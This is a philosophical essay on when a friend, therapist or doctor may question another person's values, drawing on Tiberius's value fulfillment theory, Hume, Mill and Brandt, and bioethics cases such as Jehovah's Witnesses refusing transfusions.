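# When a Helper May Question Another Person's Values

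## What it is to question someone's values

Questioning someone's values means using questions or reasons to invite her to reconsider whether to hold them. Friends do this when they discuss marriages and careers, as do therapists with clients, doctors with patients, and teachers with students who ask for guidance. In most cases of helping, however, the helper accepts the person's goals and looks for a better way to achieve them. The subject belongs partly to the ethics of helping and partly to the philosophy of well-being, the study of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, connected the two by building a theory of well-being around the problem of how to help.

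In *Helping Friends*, Tiberius describes a friend she calls Liam, who is about to marry a controlling and unappreciative man. The relationship seems to everyone around Liam to be making him unhappy and stressed. A friend could help plan the wedding or pass on advice about handling quarrels, but that would only bring Liam closer to a marriage the friend thinks he would be better off without. The friend suspects that Liam has the wrong aim. Even so, Tiberius finds it very unclear what she should do for him.

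### Values and desires

Hanel et al. (2023) note in *Value fulfillment and well-being* that psychologists often use "value" for an abstract ideal that a person treats as a guiding principle. Tiberius uses the word more broadly, to include relationships, projects and activities. On her account, a value is something a person is fairly stably motivated towards, responds to emotionally, and treats as bearing on how well her life goes. Her example in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* is someone who values being a parent. This person plans her days to include time with her child, feels joy when they are together and disappointment when she misses a ballet recital, and judges how her life is going partly by how she is doing as a parent.

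A person can have some parts of valuing without the others. She may judge that exercise matters but seldom want to do it, and feel nothing when she skips it. Tiberius would say that she values exercise, but not fully.

Desires also move people to act, but many are slight and pass quickly. A wish for ice cream may vanish when the shop is shut, and people don't judge their lives by it. Values last longer, run deeper in the emotions, and give people something to plan around. People also hold values to standards that they don't apply to mere wants, and this makes it possible to question them. It makes sense to ask whether a thing is worth valuing, and most of us think we ought to have some reason for valuing what we do. Tiberius adds, according to a review of her 2018 book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that people identify themselves by their values more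 readily than by their desires. That may be part of why doubts about a value hurt more than doubts about a whim.

A helper also needs to know whether she doubts a person's core value or the way the person pursues it. A value is core to the degree that it is important to the person, central to her other values, or valued for its own sake. Core values tend to be general, so a person has to pursue them in some particular form, called a specification. Tiberius gives the example of Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment and has dedicated herself to writing novels, but has no talent for it. Creativity is the core value and novel-writing is the specification. Without questioning the core value, a friend might suggest another art or point out the creative side of something Jane already does well.

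A smaller change still is to revise what counts as success. In the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Ask a Professor*, Tiberius describes someone who thinks that valuing music means playing an instrument at a high level. If that person can no longer play that well, she might do better to change her standards, perhaps to include appreciating other people's performances. Tiberius thinks people are unlikely to change the basic things that matter to them but can adapt how those things matter. If she is right, a helper who feels that a friend has the wrong values is usually doubting a specification or a standard of success. The helper should make that clear, since Jane could easily hear "perhaps not novels" as "perhaps you are not creative".

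### Value fulfillment theory

A helper who calls someone's value faulty needs a standard to judge it by. The natural standard is the person's own good, but philosophers disagree about what that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division of their theories into three kinds. Hedonists hold that a good life has the most pleasure and the least pain. Desire theorists hold that it is a life in which the person gets what she ultimately wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge, improve a life whether or not the person cares about them.

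None of these theories helps Liam's friend much. If Liam's good consists in getting what he wants, and he wants this marriage, the friend has little to object to. The same holds for a person with anorexia who wants above all to be thin. A desire theorist can reply that satisfying one desire may frustrate many others later. Tiberius grants this, but the theory still doesn't let us ask whether the desire itself suits a good life. An objective list gives the friend plenty to say, but the friend may end up recommending goods that don't interest Liam. *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's complaint that a good which could never engage the person would be an "intolerably alienated conception" of her good. Hawkins's own example is Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, feels drained by it and sees no value in it. It is very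 hard to believe that writing is in itself good for Samia as she now is.

Some philosophers seek a middle way by defining a person's good as what she would want if she were fully informed and rational. Critics answer that this ideal self would be a stranger to her, if the idea is coherent at all. Tiberius also appeals to an improved version of the person's own outlook, but she does not use full information as the standard of improvement. According to her value fulfillment theory, a life goes well for a person to the extent that she fulfills her appropriate values over time. Fulfilling a value means succeeding by its standards while still thinking that those standards matter. Believing that one has succeeded is not enough. If Liam values being loved, and his fiancé does not love him, Liam is failing by his own standard even if he feels sure that he is loved.

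Some evidence supports Tiberius's emphasis on fulfillment. Hanel et al. report that how important people say their values are is only weakly and inconsistently associated with their well-being, while fulfilling those values is more reliably associated with it. But that research treats values as guiding ideals, as psychologists do, so the support is indirect.

The word "appropriate" is what makes room for error. A value is appropriate if it passes three tests:

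- it suits the person's emotions and desires;
- she endorses it on reflection;
- she can fulfill it together with her other values over time.

In the alumni interview, Tiberius combines the first two tests into one, requiring that desire, emotion and judgment be in harmony, and adds that the person must be able to succeed given her circumstances. A recent handbook chapter on the theory by Tiberius and the philosopher Jason Raibley keeps the requirement of harmony. In the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'* (April 2026), Raibley says that it is good for people to value things without inner conflict, so that their motivations, judgments and feelings are "aligned", and that they need values that suit their temperament, resources and background.

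The third test is the hardest to state precisely. *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* (Davies 2023) distinguishes two readings of it. On the weaker reading, a person's values pass the test if she could in principle fulfill them together, even if the world prevents it. On the stronger reading, a value stops being appropriate as soon as she cannot in fact combine it with the rest. Davies thinks the stronger reading is implausible, and his example is persuasive. Suppose someone values becoming a chef and also values becoming an accountant, and she chooses to become a chef. If the conflict made becoming an accountant an inappropriate value, she would lose nothing by giving it up, but the choice was hard because she did lose something.

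So a clash between two values does not show that either is faulty. Tiberius discusses Bob, whose work and family compete for his time, and argues that he may well get more fulfillment overall from doing moderately well at both than from abandoning one. But the weaker reading alone would identify very few faulty values, since most pairs of values could be combined in some possible world. A helper needs a standard between the two readings, and the sensible question is how much pursuing one value interferes with the person's others. She also shouldn't expect to find a single best life using the theory. Tiberius thinks several lives of roughly equal fulfillment are usually open to a person, so the fact that Liam chose differently from his friend is not evidence that he made a mistake.

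Anorexia shows how, on this theory, a person can be mistaken by the standards of her own outlook. Valuing thinness above all competes with her physical and mental health, and can threaten her life, without which she can fulfill none of her values. This can be true even if she does not see it yet. Hawkins distinguishes goods a person already has, which must draw some positive response from her (or would if she knew of them), from goods she could come to have, which need not attract her now. The best choice for someone may be one she does not recognize as good at all, especially when its benefits would come only after a large change in her life. So Liam's present lack of interest in leaving does not settle whether leaving would be good for him.

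### Questioning and other ways of intervening

Helpers can respond to Jane's frustration as a novelist in quite different ways, and only some of them question what she values.

Suppose Jane writes novels. A friend questions her values by inviting her to reconsider them, for example by asking whether it has to be novels. Telling her that a publisher has stopped taking fiction only corrects a factual belief, and suggesting a better agent or a writing course is advice about means. Both assume that Jane will go on writing novels. Helping her work out what she cares about most, when she is unsure, also falls short of questioning, because the friend has not yet suggested that anything should change. The lines are not sharp, since a fact about her prospects may lead Jane to reconsider by herself, and a friend may mention it hoping that she will.

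Some acts go further than questioning and put pressure on Jane or take the matter out of her hands. Her friend would be withdrawing support by no longer reading her drafts, or by no longer lending her the money that pays for her writing time. Her husband would be overriding her if he intercepted her manuscripts before they reached the post. Questioning leaves the decision with Jane, who can hear the doubt, think it over and carry on.

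Tiberius lists a similar range, from giving advice and offering alternatives through withdrawing support to coercion and force. She holds that the conditions for acting grow stricter as the act grows more intrusive. She sets four conditions for discounting, ignoring or overriding a person's values, but those are mostly more serious acts than asking a question, so the same conditions may not apply in full to questioning. A helper can also discount a value silently, by leaving it out when she decides what would be good for someone, whereas questioning happens in the open and gives the person a chance to answer.

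### Internal and external criticism

A friend who does speak may offer internal or external criticism. In internal criticism, she judges a value by standards drawn from the person's own beliefs, feelings and other values. "You have always said your friends matter to you, and since you met him you hardly see them" is internal criticism of Liam's engagement, if he did say so. In external criticism, she uses a standard that does not depend on anything the person accepts, as in "A marriage between unequals is bad for anyone, however they feel about it."

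According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tiberius holds that criticism of a person's values must be internal to her system of values, because what is good for her has to be something she can see as good for her. Objectivists about well-being disagree. In conversation, Liam can check an internal criticism against what he knows of himself, and if it is right, he already has a reason to care, but he can reject a criticism based on values outside his system without contradicting himself.

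Internal criticism may still be unwelcome, and it may tell the person something she had never noticed. It is also less clearly bounded than the definition suggests, because value fulfillment theory counts values that a person may come to hold later. Tiberius discusses a friend who stays in an abusive relationship, and writes that valuing the relationship is at odds with other things the friend values more, "or should value more" if her life is to be rich in fulfillment. A helper could use that "should" to bring in almost any standard of her own and call it the person's future outlook. The criticism stays internal only if the helper can point to something about the person, such as what she misses or enjoys, that makes her likely to come to hold the value.

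Whether someone's values are morally wrong is a separate question from whether they are bad for him. Tiberius accepts that, on her theory, a bad person may fare well. Telling a friend that his ambition is cruel may be right, but it does not show that the ambition is bad for him unless he cares about not being cruel.

### Why a helper needs a reason

One might think that a mere question needs no justification, since the person can always say no. There are two reasons to think otherwise.

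One difficulty is that the helper may not know enough. To know that someone would be better off with different values, a helper must know broadly what a good life for that person would be, what form it could take, what would have to change, and whether the person can change. The person is usually a better judge of most of this, because she has lived with her own feelings and circumstances for years, though she can still be wrong. The Next Big Idea Club's *What Do You Want Out of Life?*, on Tiberius's 2023 book of that name, says that feelings reveal what people value at least as much as their thoughts do, and a friend sometimes notices a feeling before the person feeling it does. But Tiberius, in *Books & Papers*, describes a tendency to think we know what is good for other people without understanding what it is like to be them, and recommends habits of humility to counter it.

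Being doubted also does harm, even when the doubt is correct. Tiberius mentions pain and damage to the friendship, and observes that people stop confiding in a friend who criticizes their choices too often, so the friend can't help when things go wrong. A client or patient whose values a professional sets aside may feel disrespected and lose trust in the helping professions. Questioning someone's values may also do less good than the helper supposes, because success by the standards of even a poorly chosen value usually brings some pleasure and sense of accomplishment. Tiberius imagines Joe, a gay evangelical Christian whose church rejects his sexuality. A friend who urges him to change churches may only show that she doesn't understand his religious identity, and Joe may then lose confidence in one of the few people he could talk to about the problem.

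Staying silent also has risks. Tiberius thinks that friendship may require some attempt to intervene when a friend's relationship puts her and her children at risk. But for the reasons above, a helper needs grounds for questioning someone's values. In this report, "the bar" means how strong those grounds must be.

A helper in this position has to settle both whether the value is faulty and whether she is someone who may say so. Liam's case shows that the answers can differ. Tiberius thinks Liam's therapist could probably be blunt. His mother has never really accepted that he is gay, and he would suspect her motives, so she would probably help most by saying nothing, even if she is right about the man he is marrying. A licence to question a value is the set of conditions that together make it permissible for a particular helper to do so, and it depends on both answers.

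## Values that rest on false beliefs

The easiest fault for a helper to point out is a mistake of fact. If someone values a thing because of a false belief about it, the value fails by a standard they already accept, since hardly anyone wants to base their life on an error. A helper can often point this out without bringing in their own views about what is worth valuing. But people rarely hold a value for a single reason, so a helper who has found a false belief still has to work out how much the value depends on it.

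### How a value depends on a belief

Suppose Ruth and her brother Daniel run the bakery their father left them. Both believe he wanted it to stay in the family. Then they find a letter in which he hopes they will sell it and do something easier. Ruth never liked the work. She got up at four every morning for her father's sake, and after reading the letter she sees no reason to keep doing it. Daniel is upset that he misread his father for so long, but he keeps baking. He likes the work, and many of the customers have become his friends.

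Ruth and Daniel both gave the same false belief as a reason, but only Ruth's value depended on it. The test is whether the person would still hold the value if she learned the belief was false. Often the answer is a matter of degree. Daniel might carry on with less enthusiasm, or drop the parts of the business he kept only because his father was proud of them.

A belief can also be the original cause of a value without being a reason for it now. A woman takes up swimming because she wrongly thinks she has a weak back, and ten years later she swims because she loves the water. If a doctor tells her that her back was always sound, she has no reason to stop.

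In other cases the value comes first and the person adopts the belief later to justify it. A man who loves expensive watches says they are a good investment. If a helper shows him that they lose money, he says he is keeping them for his son. He may sincerely think the investment was his reason, so a helper can't rely on the reasons people give.

The test can mislead in two ways. If Ruth had also believed, wrongly, that she could not earn a living anywhere else, neither the letter nor a job offer would have changed her mind on its own. A helper who tested the two beliefs one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. A value can also outlast its reasons for a while, through habit or because giving it up would mean admitting to wasted years. A helper should therefore ask about several beliefs together and allow some time before deciding that a value has survived the test.

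The helper can often apply the test before she asserts anything. She can ask Ruth, "If it turned out that your father wanted you to sell, would you?" without either of them making a claim about what he wanted. Ruth may predict her own reaction wrongly, but her answer will still give some idea of what the bakery means to her.

In *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, the philosopher Pugh (2020) describes Isobel, a 60-year-old patient with pneumonia. Her doctor expects a short course of antibiotics to cure her and give her at least ten more years, but she refuses it, saying that she is tired of life. Her husband died five years ago and she has no close friends. Perhaps she is lonely and believes that nothing can be done about it. Pugh thinks the medical team should ask whether she has considered a befriending scheme or a social group, and correct any false beliefs she has about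 them. If she still refuses and can explain why in terms of her own values, he thinks they should respect her decision. The team can do this without disputing her view that life is no longer worth prolonging.

### From Hume to Brandt

The idea that a false belief is a special kind of fault in a desire goes back at least to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Hume wrote about "passions", which include hope, fear, grief and joy as well as desire. According to Lee's *Hume*, he argued that a passion can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or the person may choose means that won't achieve her end. Even then, Hume adds, "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment." On this view, the only thing wrong with Ruth's devotion to the bakery was what she believed about her father.

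Hume expected a passion to give way as soon as the person saw her mistake. He also held that if she is not mistaken about the facts or the means, reason can neither justify the passion nor condemn it. A helper who followed Hume strictly could only correct people's facts and advise them about means. Value fulfillment theory allows the helper to do more, because a person's values can fit badly with each other or with her feelings even when all her factual beliefs are true.

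John Stuart Mill used a similar idea to explain when one person may interfere with another. In *On Liberty*, he imagines a man about to cross a bridge that others have found unsafe. Mill says that if there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

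Mill limits helpers' freedom in his next sentence. When the danger is only possible, the man alone can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think. Most people who doubt a friend's values also face a danger that is only possible. Liam's friend cannot be certain how the marriage will turn out, and has time to talk to him.

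There is also nothing wrong with what the man on the bridge wants. He wants to get across, and his only mistake is thinking that the bridge will hold him. The example would be about values if he wanted to cross because he wrongly believed that his daughter was waiting on the other side. He would then stop wanting to cross once someone told him where she was.

Mill thinks that informing people restricts their liberty very little. He would let the state require a warning label on poison, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. That is plausible for poison, but some people would rather not know the result of a genetic test, and Daniel might have been happier without the letter. Even a plain fact can be so unwelcome that a helper should think before volunteering it.

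Hume was too optimistic in expecting passions to yield to the facts, since many smokers know that smoking is harmful and still want to smoke. The American philosopher Richard Brandt tried to address this problem in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) with a procedure he called "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person reflects repeatedly and vividly on the relevant available facts, without anyone praising or blaming what she wants. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this procedure and irrational if it would not.

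*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter that criticizes Brandt's theory, illustrates the theory with a 20-year-old who has a strong desire to start smoking. He knows that at 60 he will greatly fear dying of lung cancer, but 60 is too far away to worry him much. He has no false belief to correct. Under Brandt's procedure, if he pictured the illness clearly and often enough, the desire might disappear. The procedure can also deal with feelings that someone acquired in childhood and kept after losing the belief behind them. A man whose parents told him that all dogs bite may still dislike dogs even though he now knows that most do not bite.

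Brandt thought the procedure could also settle practical questions. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) recounts his example of a Harvard professor considering a job offer in Los Angeles. Brandt tells the professor to ask which job he would prefer after cognitive psychotherapy, and holds that he should choose that one.

### The trouble with full information

Vivid exposure can destroy a desire without giving the person any reason against it. A medical student who pictured botched operations every night might well stop wanting to be a surgeon without learning anything new or correcting a mistake. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes this objection, arguing that Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning. The chapter concludes that he can at best distinguish psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones.

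It is also unclear what "vivid" means. We can represent the risk of lung cancer with a percentage, a photograph of a lung, or the memory of an uncle's last months, and each may affect a smoker's desires differently. Velleman objects that no single way of representing a fact is ideal, so there may be no single answer to what a person would want after facing the facts. A helper who shows a smoker the photograph instead of the percentage is therefore partly choosing how the smoker's desires will change.

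In a 1995 article on full-information accounts of a person's good, Connie Rosati questions whether anyone could be fully informed about her possible lives. To compare them properly, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside, which depends on the character and feelings of the person living it. Someone who can fully appreciate the quiet of a convent may be unable to appreciate a life of gambling, and no single person could appreciate both lives as the nun and the gambler do. Even if someone could, she would have become so different that it is unclear why her original self should care what she wanted.

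I think these objections succeed against full information as a definition of a person's good, but they leave the dependence test mostly intact.

A helper needs to know only that one belief matters to Ruth and is false, not what Ruth would want if she knew everything. Correcting that belief improves Ruth's outlook by her own standards, and she remains recognizably herself.

But partial information can also mislead. Someone might tell Isobel, truthfully, that the local befriending scheme has closed, without knowing that another has opened nearby. Isobel would then have one more true belief but a less accurate picture of her prospects. A helper should therefore include the other relevant facts she knows and admit the limits of her knowledge.

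The helper may also have her own facts wrong. Tiberius advises helpers to learn more about the particular person and about human psychology, and to start from cautious assumptions about what almost everyone values, such as health and friendship. If the helper also explains how she knows what she claims, the other person can check it. For example, Liam's friend may have taken his fiancé's silence at a dinner for contempt, when Liam knows that the fiancé had just had bad news.

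### Facts, contested beliefs and judgments of worth

Ruth and a helper would agree on how to find out what her father wrote. The same goes for whether a publisher still takes fiction or whether a fiancé has debts. These are matters of fact, even when somebody refuses to accept the evidence. *Wish to die trying to live*, a paper on an English court case, discusses Sudiksha, an intensive-care patient who did not accept that she would die. The paper distinguishes a patient who cannot believe her doctors from one who can but chooses not to, and argues that only the inability could show that she lacks the capacity to decide. A helper can likewise think that someone has made a factual error without thinking her incapable of running her life.

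Careful and informed people often disagree about religious and metaphysical questions. They disagree about whether there is an afterlife, for example, and have no evidence that both sides would accept as settling it. Some religious beliefs include claims that can be checked. If a man believes that prayer alone will cure his infection, a doctor can dispute that prediction without disputing his theology.

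Some beliefs are evaluative, such as a woman's belief that anyone who hasn't built a reputation by forty has failed. She may be wrong, but no document could show that, and a helper who disputes the belief is already questioning her values.

Facts and evaluations can be hard to separate, as anorexia shows. Pugh notes that the diagnostic criteria can apply to a patient who wrongly believes she is overweight, and also to one whose weight has too much influence on how she judges herself. Only the first patient is plainly wrong about a fact. Pugh's example of Keira, who is 43 and has had severe anorexia for years, is harder. She recognizes that she is dangerously underweight and that refusing food puts her life at risk, so if she is making a mistake, it is not about those facts.

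Ordinary remarks can also mix factual claims with value judgments. When Liam says that his fiancé is good to him, he is partly reporting how the man behaves and partly judging that a good partner behaves this way. His friend might first ask what happens when the couple disagree about money, and then ask whether that counts as being good to someone.

### Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusion

Jehovah's Witnesses often refuse blood transfusions even when they will probably die without one. Philosophers and doctors have argued for decades about whether to honour these refusals. That decision is more serious than whether to ask a question, but the debate is useful here because it centres on whether an outsider may treat a contested belief as false.

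Pugh describes Jack, a 32-year-old Jehovah's Witness who is bleeding heavily after a car accident. Jack believes that he will not enter the afterlife if he accepts another person's blood. If he is right, refusing a transfusion makes sense, because even a long and happy life on earth would be worth little compared with an eternity of bliss. Any fault in his decision must therefore lie in the belief.

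According to *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy* (Bock, 2012), Witnesses understand several Bible passages as forbidding them to consume blood, including an instruction in Acts to abstain from it. The Watch Tower Society, the religion's governing organization, teaches that this applies to transfusions. When Bock wrote, the Society let each Witness decide whether to accept some blood products, such as albumin, and many Witnesses accepted dialysis.

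Savulescu and Momeyer (1997), in *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?*, argue that doctors should help patients reason as well as give them the facts. In their view, information matters because it helps people hold true beliefs, and for that people must also think rationally. Savulescu and Momeyer consider Jehovah's Witnesses' beliefs about blood irrational because the Witnesses read scripture too literally and ignore evidence about its history. This objection does not rest on the claim that God does not exist. They also find it inconsistent for a religion to forbid blood yet celebrate communion, in which believers drink the "blood" of Jesus. Even so, they do not want doctors to transfuse Witnesses against their will.

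Bock answers the charge of inconsistency well by saying that Witnesses regard the wine as only a symbol. His answer about evidence is less convincing. He suggests that only evidence from the afterlife or from God could change a Witness's mind. If so, an outsider cannot show that the belief is false, but it is also hard to see how the belief responds to evidence. Besides, whether the Bible forbids transfusions is a narrower question than whether there is an afterlife, and a Witness could be wrong about it by the standards of his own faith. Some dissident Witnesses think that most of their fellow believers are wrong about transfusions in this way.

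Bock also defends ordinary believers who rely on religious scholars they have reason to trust, since few patients, religious or not, could defend all their beliefs against experts. But he accepts that a religion is not rational if it threatens to expel members for discussing their beliefs with outsiders. One critic accuses the Watch Tower Society of doing this. A defender replies that people accept its rules freely when they join. A helper may therefore learn more by asking whether Jack has been able to discuss the doctrine openly than by arguing about it.

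In *Tales Publicly Allowed*, Martin (2007) goes further than Savulescu and Momeyer by arguing that a patient whose beliefs stop her from accurately understanding her medical needs probably lacks decision-making capacity, though she may still be competent to decide. As Pugh reports the argument, standard medical practice assumes that transfusions carry no risk of damnation, so a Jehovah's Witness who thinks they do cannot accurately assess the risks. Martin would still respect the refusal, because she thinks autonomy depends on how coherent a person's values are.

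Pugh replies that doctors don't show a belief to be false by acting as if it is. This seems right, and it applies to friends too. Jack's friend may think his belief is false and live accordingly. But she can't present it to Jack as something they both know to be false, as she could with Ruth by showing her the letter.

A choice can also rest on a plainly false belief and be no less the person's own, Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*. Taylor's example is Seamus, who grew up in Scotland and knows raccoons only from cartoons. He thinks they are a few inches long, so when he meets some of normal size in America, he calls the police to report monsters. Seamus is mistaken, but he is still directing his own actions. Taylor thinks deception is different, because a doctor who lies about a drug's side effects to make a patient take it has taken over the patient's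 decision. If Taylor is right, a helper who misrepresents the facts to change a person's bad value wrongs that person in a way the original error did not.

Pugh suggests that some Witnesses may not hold the doctrine as an ordinary belief. They may recognize that the evidence falls short but choose to live by the doctrine because doing so is part of a religious life they value. He compares them to Odysseus, who gave up some of his freedom by having his crew tie him to the mast. These Witnesses accept the doctrine because of the value, rather than the reverse, so evidence against the doctrine need not weaken the value. Other Witnesses believe the doctrine is true, and Pugh accepts that they might respond to evidence. Savulescu and Momeyer expect that many would accept blood if their beliefs were informed and rational. Nobody in this debate gives figures for how many Witnesses are of each kind.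 Someone like Jack, who simply expects to lose the afterlife, may not fit Pugh's description.

A helper can still say a lot to Jack without assuming that his religion is false. She can make sure he knows which blood products it permits, or put him in touch with a Witness who knows. If he follows none of its other rules, she can ask why this one matters so much to him, since Pugh thinks the refusal would then less clearly express his religious commitment. Tiberius also allows that a friend could try to change Joe's mind about eternal damnation, though she wonders whether he could give up the belief. So a helper may argue about a contested belief with someone who is willing to discuss it. But her own conviction that the belief is false is not enough to justify questioning the value that rests on it, and she needs a further reason that the person could recognize.

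### Whether supplying the fact is enough

When a value depends on a plain factual error, a helper should usually just supply the fact. Ruth needed to see the letter, not to be told that the bakery was a poor thing to give her life to. Showing her the letter spares her a lecture, which people can find insulting even when the reasons in it are good. If she then gives up the bakery, she does so for her own reasons. If she carries on, as Daniel did, the helper learns that the value rests on something else and can no longer object to it because of the false belief.

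Sometimes a person accepts the fact but does not connect it with the value. Ruth might read the letter, put it in a drawer and set her alarm for four. Her friend could then say, "You always told me you were doing this for him." That questions the value, but only by reminding Ruth of what she has said herself. A reminder may also be all that the smoker in Brandt's theory needs, if he has never thought of the illness and the cigarette together.

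Correcting a false belief achieves little when the person was only using it to justify the value. The watch collector will find another justification, and after he has done this two or three times, his friend should suspect that he holds the value for some other reason, perhaps because the belief helps to sustain his sense of who he is. It is also slightly dishonest for her to keep arguing about resale prices when her real worry is that he spends money his family needs. She should tell him about that worry if she has good enough grounds for it, and otherwise not question his collecting.

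## Values that undermine the person's other values

The watch collector's friend was really worried that he was spending money his family needed. If the collector cares about his family, he can check this complaint against his own values, and it may be justified even if everything he believes about watches is true. Value fulfillment theory allows many such complaints because it judges a life by how far the person fulfills her values together and over time. The review of Tiberius's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of an obsession with money or fame, which might interfere with a person's other values and leave her with less fulfillment overall.

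Almost every value interferes with a person's other values to some extent. A parent who is home for every bedtime will probably be passed over for a promotion or two. If any interference counted as a fault, a helper could object to almost everything people care about. The helper therefore has to work out what kind of damage a value does, and how much.

### How one value can damage others

Often two values conflict only because there isn't enough time for both, as with Bob's work and family. Tiberius thinks Bob probably wouldn't get far by pursuing only one, since someone who works all the time often makes little more progress than someone who stops for dinner. Like most people, Bob also has other values. Working constantly without close relationships would probably harm his health, and spending all his time on one thing would probably make his life less enjoyable.

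A value can also destroy something that all the person's other values require, such as health. Severe anorexia is a grave example. Tiberius mentions that someone might value running marathons as a means to health and fitness. If he keeps training on a stress fracture, he damages the health he was running for, and he may also find it harder to do his job or play with his children. Gambling can similarly use up the money a person needs for everything else.

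Sometimes two values contradict each other, so succeeding at one means failing at the other. Suppose Nadia values being honest with people, but also being the top seller at a firm that misleads its customers. A shorter working week wouldn't solve her problem, because every sale involves misleading a customer. Joe's commitment to a church that rejects his sexuality may create the same kind of conflict. Some contradictions disappear when the person looks at them more closely. If Nadia could sell honestly at another firm, her honesty conflicts with her current job, not with her ambition.

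Jane's problem is that her specific way of pursuing her general values may not fulfill them. She pursues creativity and accomplishment by writing novels, but Tiberius supposes that this will bring her only frustration. A friend should still ask what creativity means to her. If it means making something new, even bad novels may fulfill it, and only her wish for accomplishment suffers.

A helper can tell these problems apart by asking what would solve each one. Ten more free hours a week would help Bob, but they would not help Nadia, and Jane would spend them on another novel. The runner needs to rest his leg. Bob and the runner may need only practical advice, not a change in their values. Nadia has to give something up or change what she counts as success, while Jane can keep her core values if she finds another way to pursue them.

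Jane's friend should have an alternative in mind before suggesting that she stop. *Goal adjustment capacities and health* (2017), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier studies, found that people who take up new goals more readily tend to have somewhat better psychological health (a correlation of about 0.17). Among people at risk of depression, those who took up new goals more readily tended to have fewer depressive symptoms, while those who let goals go more readily tended to have very slightly more. These associations don't establish causation, since people who are less depressed may find it easier to start something new. Still, they give the friend some reason not to talk Jane out of novels without suggesting something to replace them.

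### How much damage is too much

A numerical example can show how the importance of a value affects the answer. The numbers are illustrative, and Tiberius does not score lives this way. Suppose work and family each have a weight of 3 for Bob, and health has a weight of 2. In life A he works most evenings and weekends, and in life B he usually goes home at six. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how far he fulfills each value by his own standards.

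| | Weight | Life A | Life B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Family | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Health | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total of weight × score | | 3.9 | 5.1 |

Life B scores higher, although Bob achieves less at work. If he moved from life B to life A, he would gain 0.2 on work, which is worth 0.6 at his weights. But he would lose 0.4 on family and 0.3 on health, which together are worth 1.8.

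Now suppose that work matters more to Bob. Life A still loses 1.8 on family and health, so it matches the other life's total only when 0.2 times the weight of work equals 1.8, which requires a weight of 9. Work would then matter three times as much to him as his family and make up nearly two-thirds of the total weight.

Few people would say that about themselves, but a composer might say it sincerely. Life A would then be no worse for her than life B, even though work would take up as much of her life as it does of Bob's. So whether it is a fault for one value to dominate a life depends on how much that value matters to the person. A friend who knows only that Bob is always at the office can't yet tell whether anything is wrong.

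The friend can't infer the weights from Bob's timetable either, because people sometimes neglect things they care about. Bob may stay late at work because of his mortgage or his boss, or out of habit. His regrets, the things he looks forward to, and what he mentions when someone asks about his year are better evidence. The scores also depend on his standards of success, which, as Tiberius told the University of Minnesota Alumni Association, can shift over time and vary from person to person. A friend might give Bob 0.2 as a father because he is never home on weeknights, while Bob and his children think the weekends are what count.

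Tiberius also warns that the "units" of value fulfillment are large, so we can't rank possible lives by tiny gains and losses. Suppose a life C gave Bob 0.8 on work, 0.5 on family and 0.5 on health. It would total 4.9 and life B 5.1, but nobody could know Bob well enough to trust that difference. A friend who would have chosen life B therefore has no grounds for questioning life C. To question Bob's values, she needs a gap at least as clear as the one between B and A, and she should check that the gap doesn't depend on one doubtful guess.

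Adding up the scores also understates the importance of health. If Bob's health in life A fell from 0.3 to zero, his total would drop by only 0.6, but a heart attack might end his career and leave his children without a father. When pursuing one value threatens something that all the others depend on, the helper should therefore ask what else the person would lose, and for how many years.

The comparison should also be limited to lives that Bob can still reach. Tiberius points out that a young person might find roughly equal fulfillment as a teacher, a doctor or a baker, but that the comparison is different after twenty years of practising law. Similarly, Bob may have had good lives without children open to him before he became a father, but now almost all of his best lives are ones in which his children are healthy and happy and he enjoys being their father. Even if a different life would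 have suited him when he was younger, he is not necessarily living badly now.

### Dahlia and self-sacrifice

Dahlia, another of Tiberius's examples, puts all her effort into fighting climate change and neglects the other things she values. Suppose she used to play in a string quartet and see her sister every week, and now does neither. Her life looks as lopsided as Bob's life A, yet many people would hesitate to call it a mistake. They would say she is sacrificing her own good for a cause.

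A theory of well-being should leave room for such sacrifices, and Tiberius agrees. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains why this is difficult for her. If Dahlia's own priorities determine what is good for her, and her first priority is the climate, then a life of campaigning seems best for her and she sacrifices nothing. Tiberius answers that Dahlia gives up long-term fulfillment for what she values most at the moment.

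The reviewer doubts that this answer works. A self-sacrificing act must leave the person worse off, and she must know that it will, or it is only a mistake. It also can't come from weak will, as when someone has another drink knowing she will regret it. She must give up her own good for something she thinks more important. But in value fulfillment theory, Dahlia's good already reflects the weight of all her values in her circumstances. If she acts against it, she has given some of those values too little weight, which is irrational, and self-sacrifice is not supposed to be irrational. If she has given all of them their proper weight, she has just made a hard choice, as Bob would if he turned down a promotion.

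The reviewer argues that looking at the long term does not help either, because Tiberius accepts that a longer period of fulfillment is not always better. Perhaps Dahlia could not live with herself if she did anything else. Campaigning might then give her as much fulfillment as any life open to her.

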